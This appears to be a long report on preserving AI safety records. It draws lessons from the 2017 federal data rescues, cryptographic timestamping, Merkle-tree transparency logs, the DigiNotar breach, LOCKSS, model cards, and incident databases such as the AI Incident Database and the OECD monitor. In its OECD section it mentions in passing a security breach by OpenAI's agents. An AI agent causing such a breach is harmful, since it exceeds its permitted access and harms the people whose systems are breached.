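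At the events, volunteers called *seeders* browsed agency websites and nominated pages to the Internet Archive with a browser extension. If a page held something a crawler would miss, they marked it "uncrawlable" and passed it to other volunteers:

1. *Researchers* examined the page to find out what data it held and how the site delivered it.
2. *Harvesters* found a way to download the data, often by writing a program for that one site.
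3. *Checkers* looked for missing pieces. The Penn Program in Environmental Humanities' *Data Refuge Paths* told them to ask whether the package would "make sense to a scientist".
4. *Baggers* compared the files with the original address and put them in a "bag", a standard package that includes technical details and a list of hashes.
5. *Describers* wrote an entry in DataRefuge's public catalogue and linked it to the bag.

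The guide by DataRefuge and EDGI assigned each stage to someone with the right skills and called for tracking the data between stages. In practice, according to one copy of DataRefuge's *DataRescue Workflow*, the app for managing the work had no checking stage, and the baggers, who packaged the data, also checked it. The same volunteer could therefore decide that a dataset was complete and package it.

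The tracking was meant to establish a *chain of custody*, a record of where a file came from, who copied it and how, and who passed it on. Janz and the other organisers had realised that copying was not enough. Once the original is gone, nobody can compare the copy with it, and a scientist or a court would have little reason to trust a file from a stranger's laptop. A documented history gives them something to check, though they still have to trust the volunteers who wrote it. Hashes and digital signatures can partly replace that trust.

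EDGI reported that volunteers had nominated 63,076 pages, of which 21,798, or about 35%, contained datasets or other content that needed special handling. The DataRefuge repository ended up with around 400 datasets. One dataset can cover many pages, so the page and dataset counts aren't directly comparable, but most of the content that needed special handling evidently never got through all five stages.

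Dataset counts are hard to compare. Data Rescue Boulder, a Colorado group, republished 2.65 million datasets from StreamCat, a single federal collection on small streams, according to Water Education Colorado's *Data Rescue*. By that count, that one collection was thousands of times larger than everything in DataRefuge.

The volunteers may have achieved more by supplying seeds, the web addresses where crawlers start. The End of Term participant who gave the size of the 2016 collection wrote that more than 100,000 of its seeds came from the events and their tools, compared with about 15,000 from the project's ordinary nomination form.

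### EDGI watches the websites

EDGI also monitored changes to agency websites after the inauguration. In August 2017 it was tracking about 25,000 federal pages, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *What we’ve learned about the Trump administration’s changes to government websites* (2017). By 2018 the list had grown to about 40,000 addresses, most of them at the EPA, the Energy Department, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. EDGI's experts had picked the first pages, members of the public suggested others, and a crawler found more by following links from those pages. Each week, analysts reviewed the latest changes to the pages assigned to them.

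The analysts had documented more than 1,000 changes by the end of Trump's first term, according to EDGI's *New Report Shows Pattern Under Trump of Federal Agencies Removing Public Information* (2021). Half of the changes concerning regulations removed information, 15% altered language and 10% made the site harder to navigate, according to infoDOCKET's summary, *New Report from EDGI* (2021).

The best-known removal came in April 2017, when the EPA took down its climate change section, which dated from the Clinton administration. In a notice on a help page, the agency said it was revising its site to fit its priorities under Trump and Scott Pruitt, the EPA's new head. According to Nost and colleagues, the EPA deleted that notice in October 2018 without having restored the section. The agency kept an official archive of the English pages but not the Spanish ones.

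The EPA also redirected its whole site on the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era climate regulation, to one page about "energy independence" more than two years before it repealed the rule. People could not read the EPA's explanation of the rule on its website during the public comment period on the repeal. An agency could undermine a consultation on AI testing in the same way, by removing the background documents while comments are open.

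EDGI could not measure the overall change from its weekly reviews, so Nost and colleagues compared Wayback Machine copies of the same pages from the first half of 2016 and the first half of 2020. They avoided the end of 2016 because some agencies had started to distance themselves from climate change right after the election. The EPA's Climate Ready Water Utilities programme, for example, had become Creating Resilient Water Utilities.

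Of the 40,378 addresses on EDGI's list, 9,144 had copies from both periods and met a few other conditions, and the comparison worked for 8,813 of them. A program counted 13 terms on each page, ignoring menus and footers. Total uses of "climate change" fell by 38% between the two periods. *New Report Analyzes Changes to Climate Topics*, an earlier EDGI analysis by Nost, Gehrke and colleagues, found a 26% drop between 2016 and 2018 in the use of a group of terms that also included "clean energy" and "adaptation". Use of vaguer terms such as "resilience" rose by 26% over the same two years.

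Much of the 38% fall came from whole pages that the EPA had withdrawn, since every mention on a missing page counted as a loss. Officials also deleted the two words from some federal pages, which is often assumed to explain the whole fall. The sample included only pages that EDGI expected to matter and that had early copies, so the figure isn't an estimate for the government as a whole.

According to the study's abstract, the EPA removed access to "as much as 20%" of its website. Nost and colleagues had mapped the links among 2,478 EPA pages and found that by 2020 no other page in the sample linked to 20.25% of them. Some of those pages were gone, but others may have stayed at their old addresses, where visitors could reach them only by searching or by knowing the address. The EPA had removed 22,023 links and added 26,368, though many of the new ones were footer links to the same two pages.

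It is also unclear where on the websites the changes were concentrated. The abstract mentions highly visible pages, but in the results, use of "climate change" fell more on pages deep inside the sites. The EPA accounts for much of that difference because it removed entire sections. The Agriculture Department, the Forest Service and the Energy Department cut the term more from prominent pages.

Cabinet-level bodies, whose heads are closest to the President, made larger and more consistent changes to climate language. This may reflect political pressure, but Nost and colleagues did not try to establish who ordered what. They cite a 2018 survey in which 31% of respondents at the EPA and 26% at the Interior Department agreed that they avoided working on climate change or using the term. If an employee rewrites a page to stay out of trouble, there may be no order for a FOIA request to uncover.

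### Did the data disappear?

Most of the evidence contradicts the popular story that volunteers saved climate data the Trump administration was about to destroy. Nost and colleagues, who belong to the group that was watching most closely, write that watchdogs mostly saw no outright destruction of data. Rothfritz interviewed 16 people from the movement in early 2025 and concludes that the feared purges did not happen. Johnson and Kubas found that much of what volunteers had downloaded was still available on government websites.

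Agencies mostly removed the pages that told the public what the data meant or what a regulation did. EDGI's *Changing the Digital Climate* has a chapter on describing website changes accurately, with a section on misused language and misunderstandings. An agency can keep every temperature reading online and still make it much harder for a non-specialist to learn what the readings show. Anyone archiving AI test reports therefore also needs to copy the pages around them, such as announcements and summaries for general readers.

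Some apparent removals had innocent, or at least plausible, explanations. In 2017 the National Park Service took down the climate action plans of 92 parks, then put them back after making them comply with accessibility rules. When some federal datasets disappeared, officials blamed a glitch during work on metadata. The Agriculture Department said it removed its animal welfare records in February 2017 because of a website review unrelated to the new administration. The Humane Society had threatened legal action, and the department restored the search tool in August.

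The volunteers still had some reason to worry. The administration deleted working tools, including the Clean Power Plan's calculators for emissions and financial incentives, according to the National Security Archive's *Disappearing Data* (2025). A snapshot of a calculator's page may not preserve a working calculator. Nobody had a full inventory of federal data, so a small dataset could also have vanished unnoticed.

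The monitoring may also have discouraged some changes. An EPA employee told a reporter that nobody wanted to touch the website for fear of the news stories that would follow. This one anecdote concerns publicity about changes, so it is little evidence of whether downloading the data deterred anyone. But it suggests that an archive of AI documents should announce the changes it detects as well as store the old versions.

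### What the rescuers would do differently

By the summer of 2017 the organisers of DataRefuge had concluded that they could not rely on volunteers with laptops in the long term. There was too much federal data, and it was too badly inventoried, for anyone to copy it all or to know what share they had copied. The volunteers had also started late. Most addresses on EDGI's list had no usable copy from the first half of 2016, and nobody could make one in 2017. The most useful copies for the later study were routine ones that the Internet Archive had made before anyone was alarmed.

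Choosing what to copy is easier when there is a specific threat. NYU Data Services' *The Challenge of Rescuing Federal Data* describes how Stanford University downloaded all the map data of the Department of Housing and Urban Development after Republican lawmakers attacked it. Stanford's library described each dataset and added it to its own search system. This was a much smaller job than saving "climate data", and a permanent institution was responsible for the result. AI safety records need less triage because a small archive could copy every published system card and government test report.

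Metadata, the information that explains what a file contains, was the weakest part of the DataRefuge collection. Johnson and Kubas judged it generally inadequate for preservation and blamed a workflow that put chain of custody ahead of usability. A file with a fully documented chain of custody can still be useless if nobody recorded what its columns mean or which units it uses. The End of Term partners had an easier task. The Internet Archive automatically generated catalogue records for more than 6,000 websites, according to the End of Term Web Archive's *Building the Collections*. This works for web pages, which readers can largely understand without added description, but someone has to record the test conditions for a table of test scores.

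Copies also go out of date, because many federal datasets grow every month and a snapshot from 2017 soon falls behind the live version. One of Rothfritz's interviewees compared the downloads to putting the family valuables in jars and burying them in the backyard. The interviews took place in the first weeks of Trump's second term, which may have affected the interviewees' memories, but their doubts about snapshots match what the organisers wrote in 2017.

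The volunteer effort faded quickly. According to C&RL News' *Scholarly Communication*, the number of events peaked in March 2017 and the organisers retired their workflow that spring. They helped to form the Libraries+ Network, through which large institutions were supposed to take over the work, and held a meeting in May. Johnson and Kubas later found that the network had made no significant progress and that its latest blog post dated from June. One of Rothfritz's interviewees recalled a meeting at which big institutions tried and failed to agree on sharing the work.

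EDGI lasted much longer, largely on donated labour and small grants, according to SSRC's *Environmental Data and Governance in the Trump Era*. Its volunteers had regular assignments, a fixed list of pages and a steady stream of findings to publish, which is probably easier to sustain than a series of emergencies. EDGI was still counting website changes when Trump returned to office, and it found 632 important changes in the first hundred days of his second term, compared with 371 in the same period of 2017, according to Michigan Public's *Far more environmental data is being deleted in Trump's second term* (2025). *Data Rescue as a Social Movement* (Kellam, 2026) describes how the Data Rescue Project, which volunteers founded in 2025, drew on the lessons of 2017.

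## Proving that a copy is unaltered, 1991 to 2026

A rescued copy is only useful if people believe it matches the original. Suppose somebody has a PDF of a withdrawn AI test report, and the agency says one of the scores is false. A hash of the PDF helps only if there is evidence that the hash existed before anyone had a reason to change the score.

### Linked timestamps

Scientists have long used notebooks to prove when they had an idea. The pages are numbered and sewn in, the scientist leaves none blank, and a notary or manager signs the notebook regularly. But someone can edit a digital file without leaving a trace. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed an equivalent for files.

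"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" (1991) begins with a service that receives a document, notes the date and keeps a copy. Such a service could read the document or lose it, and storing long documents would be expensive. The customer can avoid these problems by sending only a hash, which the service dates, signs and returns. But a dishonest service could still put a false date on a friend's document.

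Haber and Stornetta's remedy was to link each certificate to the one before it. Certificate number *n* contains the time, the customer's identity, the hash that the customer sent, and some linking information:

L(n) = ( t(n−1), id(n−1), y(n−1), H(L(n−1)) )

Here t, id and y are the time, customer and document hash from the previous request, and the last item is a hash of the previous certificate's linking information. Each certificate therefore depends on all the earlier ones. To backdate a document to March, the service would have to insert the document's hash into certificates it issued in March, which other customers already hold. The service can't postdate a document either, because the certificate would need hashes from requests that have not yet arrived.

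A doubter can ask the next customer for their certificate, then the customer after that, and so on. The only remaining way to cheat is to fabricate a chain so long that the doubter gives up. Haber and Stornetta also described a scheme with no central service, in which the document's hash determines which *k* members of a group must date and sign it. A cheat has to keep altering the document until its hash selects only accomplices. If 90% of the members were willing to lie and *k* were 500, that would take nearly 10²³ attempts on average.

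A simpler safeguard is to publish hashes in a newspaper. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested combining a day's hashes into one and printing it as an advertisement, which libraries in many places would keep on microfilm. The company Surety has used the linking scheme since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) has photographs of Haber in 2018 with the company's current hash in the New York Times. To change Surety's past records, a forger would have to alter old newspapers in libraries all over the world.

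A timestamp proves only that a document existed by a certain date. The author may have written it years earlier. Timestamps are most convincing when nobody could have known at the time which documents would matter. Haber and Stornetta gave the example of a company that handles many papers a day, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. If the company had routinely timestamped everything, it would be too late to doctor those few. They also suggested listing the hashes of each day's documents and timestamping the list. An auditor could then spot documents that the company had destroyed, because their hashes would still be on the list.

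A timestamp can also stop being reliable if cryptographers break its hash function by finding a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The 1991 paper cited a hash function called MD4 as a practical choice, and cryptographers had broken it by the mid-1990s. Before the old function fails, the owner has to timestamp the document and its certificate together with a newer one. Haber and Stornetta first thought it was enough to timestamp the certificate alone, but Bayer and colleagues pointed out that once forgers can make a second document with the old hash, the renewed certificate fits the forgery equally well.

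### Merkle trees

Checking a long chain is slow, because a doubter who already trusts only one certificate in a million may have to follow a million links to reach it. Bayer and colleagues replaced the chain with a tree of hashes, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had used earlier for a directory of encryption keys.

Take a log of eight documents, D1 to D8. The operator hashes each document, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the *root*, remains:

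```
                        root
                 /                \
          H1234                      H5678
         /     \                    /     \
      H12       H34              H56       H78
     /   \     /   \            /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4          H5   H6   H7   H8
    |    |    |    |           |    |    |    |
    D1   D2   D3   D4          D5   D6   D7   D8
```

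H34, for example, is the hash of H3 followed by H4. Now suppose a reader has a copy of D3 and a trustworthy copy of the root. To show that D3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The reader then does the following:

1. Hash the copy of D3 to get H3.
2. Hash H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. Hash H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. Hash H1234 with H5678, and compare the result with the root.

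If the two match, the copy is the document in the log. This is an *inclusion proof*, and it doesn't require the reader to see any of the other seven documents. Changing a single character of D3 would change H3, and therefore H34, H1234 and the root the reader computes. Replacing the three hashes from the operator wouldn't help a forger, because nobody knows how to find substitutes that would produce the true root from a false document.

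Each step up the tree halves the number of branches, so proving that a document is in a log of *n* documents takes about log₂(*n*) hashes. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes.

| Documents in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 960 bytes |

The number of documents in a real log is rarely a power of two. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the specification for logs of web certificates, splits the list at the largest power of two below the number of documents and hashes each part separately, so some documents have shorter proofs. In a log of seven, the last document's proof needs only two hashes. The specification also puts one byte in front of the data when hashing a document and a different byte when hashing a pair of hashes. Without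 these bytes, a forger could present the 64 bytes of H3 and H4 as a document, because they would hash to H34.

### Checking that nothing has disappeared

A *transparency log* is a public, append-only list of hashes that lets outsiders detect whether entries have been altered or removed. An inclusion proof alone is not enough, because an operator could drop D3 and publish a new tree without it, and readers who never ask for D3 would not notice.

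A *consistency proof* shows that today's log begins with exactly the entries in yesterday's. Suppose the example log had six documents yesterday, so its root was the hash of H1234 and H56. Today it has eight, and the operator supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The reader checks that H1234 and H56 combine to give yesterday's root, and that all three hashes combine to give today's. An operator who has removed or edited any of the first six documents cannot find hashes that pass both tests. For a million entries the proof has at most 21 hashes, so an outsider can check a large log every hour without downloading it.

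The operator also signs each new root along with the date and the number of entries. This signed record is called a *signed tree head*, and it prevents the operator from later denying that they published that version. If no consistency proof can connect two signed tree heads from the same log, anyone who has both can show them to others as evidence of cheating.

An operator could still keep two trees, one with an embarrassing report and one without, and show each to different people. Everyone would receive valid signatures and valid proofs, because each tree is consistent with its own past, so someone would have to see tree heads from both to detect the deception. Ben Laurie and colleagues expected readers to guard against this by "gossiping", or exchanging the tree heads they had received, but left the method to a later document. In a 2014 magazine article, also titled *Certificate Transparency*,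 Laurie wrote that what to exchange and when was still an open question, though he called every other task in the system straightforward.

*Witnesses* are a more organised form of gossip. A witness is an independent party that stores the last tree head it signed for a log. *Can I Get a Witness Network*, from transparency.dev, explains that a witness signs a new tree head only after verifying a consistency proof between the old one and the new one. The witness doesn't need to read the documents to do this. Readers then reject any tree head without enough witness signatures.

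Readers have to rely on overlapping sets of witnesses. If one reader relies on two witnesses in Europe and another on two in America, the operator can show each pair a different tree, and nobody will notice. If both readers require signatures from any three of the same five witnesses, at least one witness must have signed for both, so the operator needs a dishonest witness to show the readers different trees undetected. The choice of witnesses matters particularly for political erasure because five offices of one government could all receive the same order.

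This part of the technology is still new. In April 2026 the team at transparency.dev had test witnesses running but was still preparing its production witness.

### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

The largest transparency logs exist because of a computer break-in at a Dutch company. When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a *certificate*, a statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that site, signed by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 browsers accepted certificates from several hundred of these authorities, and any of them could issue one for any site.

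DigiNotar was one of these authorities. According to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of the official investigation by the security firm Fox-IT, an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The company noticed the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed a certificate for google.com. Somebody used that certificate for weeks to intercept traffic to Google, until its contents appeared publicly on 28 August. The investigators counted 298,140 internet addresses among the victims, 95% of them in Iran, but called the count a very rough guide to the number of people affected.

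Investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not say whether there were more. The intruder had taken over the servers where DigiNotar kept its logs and had tampered with the logs. Suspicious entries could still be clues, but a lack of them did not rule out more false certificates. Any custodian who keeps both the records and the only log of changes to them has the same weakness. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government had also used its certificates, and Laurie recalls that withdrawing them stopped people in the Netherlands from buying and selling cars or clearing customs electronically.

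Less than three months after the google.com certificate came to light, *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011) proposed publishing every certificate in an auditable log. The aim was to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for an authority to issue a certificate without the site owner's knowledge. Laurie, Langley and Kasper turned the proposal into the 2013 specification, RFC 6962.

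Before a certificate authority issues a certificate, it sends the details to a log. The log's operator returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. The website presents this promise with its certificate, and browsers that require the promise reject any certificate without one. Google engineers had wanted to include an inclusion proof, which shows that the entry is already in the log, but according to Laurie the certificate authorities would not accept the delay while a log's copies synchronised. A promise is weaker evidence because somebody has to check afterwards that the operator kept it. Valsorda, the cryptographer who designed the newer logs, notes that transparency logs outside the certificate system now have users check the inclusion proof.

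The log does not identify false certificates, so Google has to look for unexpected certificates in its own name or pay someone to look. In September 2015 it found one that the certificate authority Symantec had issued without permission, and Symantec revoked it within three days. Under the same system, browsers would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's google.com certificate unless the intruder had entered it in a public log.

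### What the logs cost to run

McPherrin (2025), in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, counted more than a dozen log services in June 2025, most belonging to certificate authorities. Anyone may start a log, but browser developers decide which logs to accept, and they prefer stable organisations. An operator does not need a formal audit because outsiders can check its log by watching it.

Growth nearly made the original design unaffordable. Aas (2025) points out in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues most of the world's publicly trusted certificates, now issues more in a day than existed in 2013. It kept its logs in databases, split by date into pieces of 7 to 10 terabytes, at a cost approaching a million dollars a year. People who tried to download everything overloaded the servers, and limits on downloading made the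 logs harder to monitor. Some important logs across the system also broke their 24-hour promise, and browsers can stop trusting a log that does so.

The newer design stores the tree as ordinary files, or *tiles*, with 256 hashes or certificates in each. A tile never changes once it is full, so any web server or storage service can serve it. The operator also adds each certificate to the tree before replying, which removes the 24-hour wait. McPherrin put the cost of one such log, which Valsorda runs on a single server, at about $10,000 a year. A log of AI safety documents would be far smaller, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

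Certificate logs are eventually shut down, however. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its old-style logs on 28 February 2026, and in December 2025 it was still investigating whether to convert them for archiving (McPherrin, 2025, *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*). It also switches off newer logs in stages. In January 2026 it announced that the ones for 2025 would stay online until at least the end of February (McPherrin, 2026, *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*). These shutdowns do little harm because certificates expire, but people may want to check a government report decades later. That check still works after the log has gone, provided somebody has kept the report, its inclusion proof and a signed tree head.

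Logging is meanwhile becoming harder to avoid. DigiCert, another certificate authority, told customers that Google Chrome's rules required authorities to log every public certificate from 15 June 2026, including those issued only for testing. Under the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), an authority would issue a certificate by entering it in its own log. Outside parties would check and sign the log, and could also mirror it if they wished.

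### LOCKSS

Proof that a copy is genuine is useful only if a copy survives, and LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") tries to ensure that one does by keeping many. Victoria Reich and David Rosenthal started it at Stanford University in 1998, when libraries were beginning to rent access to journals on publishers' websites instead of owning them on paper. Their *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture* (2025) describes it as an attempt to make the web work the way paper did. To recall a printed government document, officials had to ask more than a thousand depository libraries to withdraw it, so librarians would know about the recall.

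Each library in a LOCKSS network runs an inexpensive computer, or "box", that collects web pages with the publisher's permission and never deletes them. If the publisher's site fails, readers get the library's copy. The boxes regularly compare their copies and vote. A box that loses the vote has probably suffered damage, so it fetches a good copy from another library. The system does not depend on any one machine being reliable, or on a person opening a damaged file.

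An attacker could take over enough boxes to outvote the rest and make them replace their good copies with a false text. Rosenthal and a group of Stanford doctoral students simulated such attacks for a 2003 paper. In their design, each box polls a random sample of the others, nobody can speed up the polls, and voting takes computing time. A box that loses a poll by a wide margin repairs its copy. A close result, which ordinary disk failures rarely produce, sets off an alarm for a human to investigate. In the simulations, even a powerful attacker who kept at it for years had only a small chance of doing irreparable damage before someone noticed.

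The real boxes were less independent than the simulated ones. Reich and Rosenthal hoped that several teams would write their own versions of the software, but Stanford did nearly all the programming, and the libraries ended up running the same code. One security flaw could therefore expose every box at once, and the voting would then offer little protection. The network also stopped being open to everyone because the project needed its users to pay.

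LOCKSS has nevertheless rescued lost material. *Heterocycles*, a chemistry journal, ceased publication in 2023 after fifty years and vanished from its publisher's website, so even subscribers lost access. A closed network called CLOCKSS had copies in eleven libraries in six countries, and in June 2024 the University of Edinburgh and Stanford put all 106 volumes online for anyone to read. Librarians have run a separate network for US government documents since 2008, in partnership with the Government Publishing Office, and eleven Canadian academic libraries run one for Canadian government documents.

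Agreement among libraries does not prove that a page is unaltered. If most of them collected it after a silent edit, a vote could favour the edited text. A log entry from before the edit would show which version is older, even if only one library still had that version. Copies can also differ without tampering, because publishers add advertisements, download counts and personal watermarks that vary from one visitor to the next. LOCKSS had to filter these out before comparing copies, and the *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture* describes keeping the filters accurate as a continual task.

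### What a log cannot do

A transparency log usually holds only hashes, so a reader who finds an entry for a missing document learns only that the document existed. An agency could therefore log the hash of a secret report on the day it was finished without revealing its contents, and people could check the text when it was released years later. Redactions would prevent this check, because deleting even one name changes the hash. If the agency hashed each page separately and combined the hashes in a small tree, readers could still check the pages released in full.

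An entry also doesn't show who wrote the document. If someone logs a forged report on the same day that the agency logs the real one, both have valid timestamps. Someone could also log several versions of a prediction and later reveal only the one that came true. The publisher's digital signature lets readers tell the real report from the forged one, but neither a signature nor a timestamp shows that the test results in a report are accurate.

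A log also doesn't reveal a document that nobody entered. Certificate Transparency largely solves this problem because browsers reject certificates that are not in a log, so a certificate authority that skips the log has no usable certificates to sell. PDF readers make no such check, so a government report opens normally whether or not anyone logged it.

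## Model cards, incident databases and government AI tests take shape, 2018 to 2024

The main kinds of AI safety document date from 2018 or later. Their designers mostly wanted to inform users, buyers and regulators of AI systems, and paid less attention to who would keep old copies.

### Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record. Makers of electronic components already supplied datasheets showing how a part performs under different conditions, but machine learning had no equivalent. A card would name the developer, date and version, explain what the model was for, and give separate test results for different groups of people. In one example, a program that detects smiles in photographs, the separate results showed that when the program labelled someone as smiling,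 it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. An average would have hidden this difference.

The second example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a program that scores online comments for toxicity, with results for versions 1 and 5 shown side by side. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 was fairer. Mitchell and colleagues used the comparison to argue that developers should update the card with every release, but they did not ask developers to keep the earlier cards. A developer could follow this advice by replacing the old figures with the new ones, which would remove the published evidence of the fault. Mitchell and colleagues also warned that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and recommended outside audits alongside model cards.

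Model cards spread widely on Hugging Face, but developers filled them in unevenly. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards and found that developers most often left out the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Safety researchers would most want the last two. The paper also found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads. This gives developers a reason to write cards, but not to preserve old versions.

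The largest developers moved to longer documents that covered the whole product, including the filters and usage rules around the model. OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and one of about 60 pages for GPT-4 in March 2023. The terms "model card" and "system card" still overlap. Anthropic called its March 2024 document for Claude 3 a model card, although it reported tests for dangerous capabilities much as a system card would.

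### Where the cards are kept

On Hugging Face, the card is a text file in the model's Git repository. Git stores each change as a *commit*, whose identifier is a hash that depends on the files and the previous commit's identifier. This resembles Haber and Stornetta's chain of timestamps. Someone who recorded an earlier identifier can tell whether the owner has since rewritten the history before it. Anyone can also copy a public repository, including its history, with a single command.

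A model card's commit history does not prove when the author wrote the text, because the date on each commit comes from the author's computer. The owner can also erase the history without deleting the card, using a function in Hugging Face's software that irreversibly squashes all the commits on a branch into one. Readers then see only the current card unless somebody copied the repository earlier.

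A system card is usually a PDF on the developer's own website. The developer can silently replace it with a new file at the same address, as Zhu found companies doing with their safety frameworks. GPT-4's card was better protected than most because OpenAI also attached it to a technical report on arXiv. This server for research papers keeps every version and normally leaves earlier ones readable even if the authors withdraw the paper. Any developer could also post its cards there at almost no cost.

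### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 and opened it to the public two years later. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies and non-profit groups fund and govern together, supported the database at first. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, now runs it.

The AI Incident Database's early collection came mostly from Google searches. According to the database's account of its history, the research assistant Sam Yoon took links from two existing lists, used them to choose search terms, and opened anything that looked relevant in the first three pages of results. The collection therefore depended on what journalists had covered and how Google ranked it.

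The database separates *reports*, which are source documents, from *incidents*, the events they describe. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* gives the example of incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which had 18 reports. Collecting several reports per incident was meant to capture disagreement about what had happened, but it also helps preserve the record, because if one newspaper deletes its article, the other 17 reports are still there.

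*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) quotes the AI Incident Database's inclusion rule: "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." By then the editors had a backlog of submissions about risks that had not yet led to any event, and they created a separate category for them called "issues".

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) turns the rule into five questions. Editors ask whether a specific event occurred, whether an AI system can be identified, whether the system helped cause the event, whether someone was harmed or nearly harmed, and whether at least one source supports all this. Roughly, the system counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened in much the same way without it. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented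 the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't.

Under these rules, failures that occur only in testing are normally not incidents. If government testers find that a model will help with a cyberattack, the editors could store a news story about the finding as an issue, but they would not give it an incident number unless somebody was harmed or nearly harmed. The database is therefore a poor backup for evaluations, though it is probably the best-preserved collection of AI safety material in private hands.

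Its main strength is that it stores the text of its sources. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat entering a report as preserving evidence. Editors copy the complete article, remove menus and advertising, note the download date, and leave the wording unchanged. If the publisher later removes the article, readers still have its text. The Agent Incident Registry would lose much more because it stores only short quotations.

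The stored text is still weaker evidence than an exact copy. Because editors strip out parts of the page and reformat the rest, a hash of their version will not match a hash of the publisher's file. A reader who doubts a sentence has to trust the editor or find the page in a web archive. The guide recommends keeping the original file only when the conversion was unusually heavy. News articles are also under copyright, so a publisher that wanted one forgotten could ask the database's operators to remove the text, and might succeed.

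The editors also revise their own writing. In 2020 McGregor chose to leave incidents untitled, expecting descriptions to change as people learned more. Atherton (2026) writes in *AI Incident Roundup* that incidents now have titles, which editors may revise when they review older records. Editors can also remove an incident if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. If they merge two records for the same company or product, they can't undo it with the ordinary tools. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to correct errors openly and to leave a note when they change what an incident covers. Readers of the live site can't easily check whether editors follow this internal rule.

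The AI Incident Database publishes *snapshots*, which are downloadable backups fixed at a date. A reader with old copies could compare two of them to see which entries had changed or disappeared in between. The project's instructions for programmers explain how to restore a full backup on another machine, so a library could run a working mirror with modest effort. It would have to download new snapshots regularly, since each one doesn't include what editors added afterwards.

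The collection had more than 1,000 reports in 2020 and more than 5,000 by January 2026. From May to July 2026 the editors added 148 incidents, numbered 1471 to 1618. The highest number only roughly indicates how many incidents the database holds, because editors retire duplicates, and it does not measure how fast AI harms are increasing. Atherton explains that a cluster of cases from Kosovo in that batch came from a decision to go back through the local press after the country's election.

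The most likely threat to the database is lack of money. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, reported that hosting costs jumped in December 2025, when traffic outgrew the free capacity of its servers. In November alone, the site sent out as much data as nearly 80,000 downloads of the entire database would require. Most of that was presumably ordinary browsing and automated visits, so it doesn't mean that thousands of people hold full copies. McGregor sought sponsors among companies that sell AI compliance services, offering them early access to data and direct input into the database's development. Sponsorship could keep the site running, but it would also give companies with a commercial interest some influence over the organization that keeps the records.

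McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build and share collections of their own, but in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) he concedes that this has not happened in the way he expected. Companies know the most about their own failures, but in a lawsuit an opposing lawyer would demand any frank written account of a harm. McGregor thinks governments find it politically easier to collect reports of security flaws than reports of harm, which could increase the liabilities of powerful companies. The European Union and California now require companies to report some serious incidents to authorities, and H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, would create a path to federal reporting.

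### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, took a different approach with its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find events in the news and AI to write the summaries and assign the labels. The OECD's *AI Incidents* dates the project's first phase to 2023. The articles come from Event Registry, a company that groups news stories about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts the volume at more than 150,000 articles a day, while another OECD page gives 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day.

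By mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AIM* page listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the highest number in the AI Incident Database. The two totals measure different things. The monitor defines a *hazard* as something that could plausibly lead to harm, and its software applies that definition broadly. Its hazards that month included a bank chief's warning about job losses and an argument over whether AI would crash the price of Bitcoin. One entry combined a security breach by OpenAI's agents with an unrelated copyright lawsuit against the company. The monitor is useful for finding stories that human editors missed, but anyone relying on an entry has to read the articles behind it.

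Those articles stay with their publishers. The monitor's listing contains a short AI-written summary and a machine-generated explanation of how the event was classified. If the articles disappeared, a reader could be left with a summary that may be wrong and nothing to check it against. The OECD is a fairly safe custodian because no single government can order it to delete an entry, but it would be preserving much less than the AI Incident Database does.

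| Document | Who holds the original | Earlier versions | What is left if the original goes |
|---|---|---|---|
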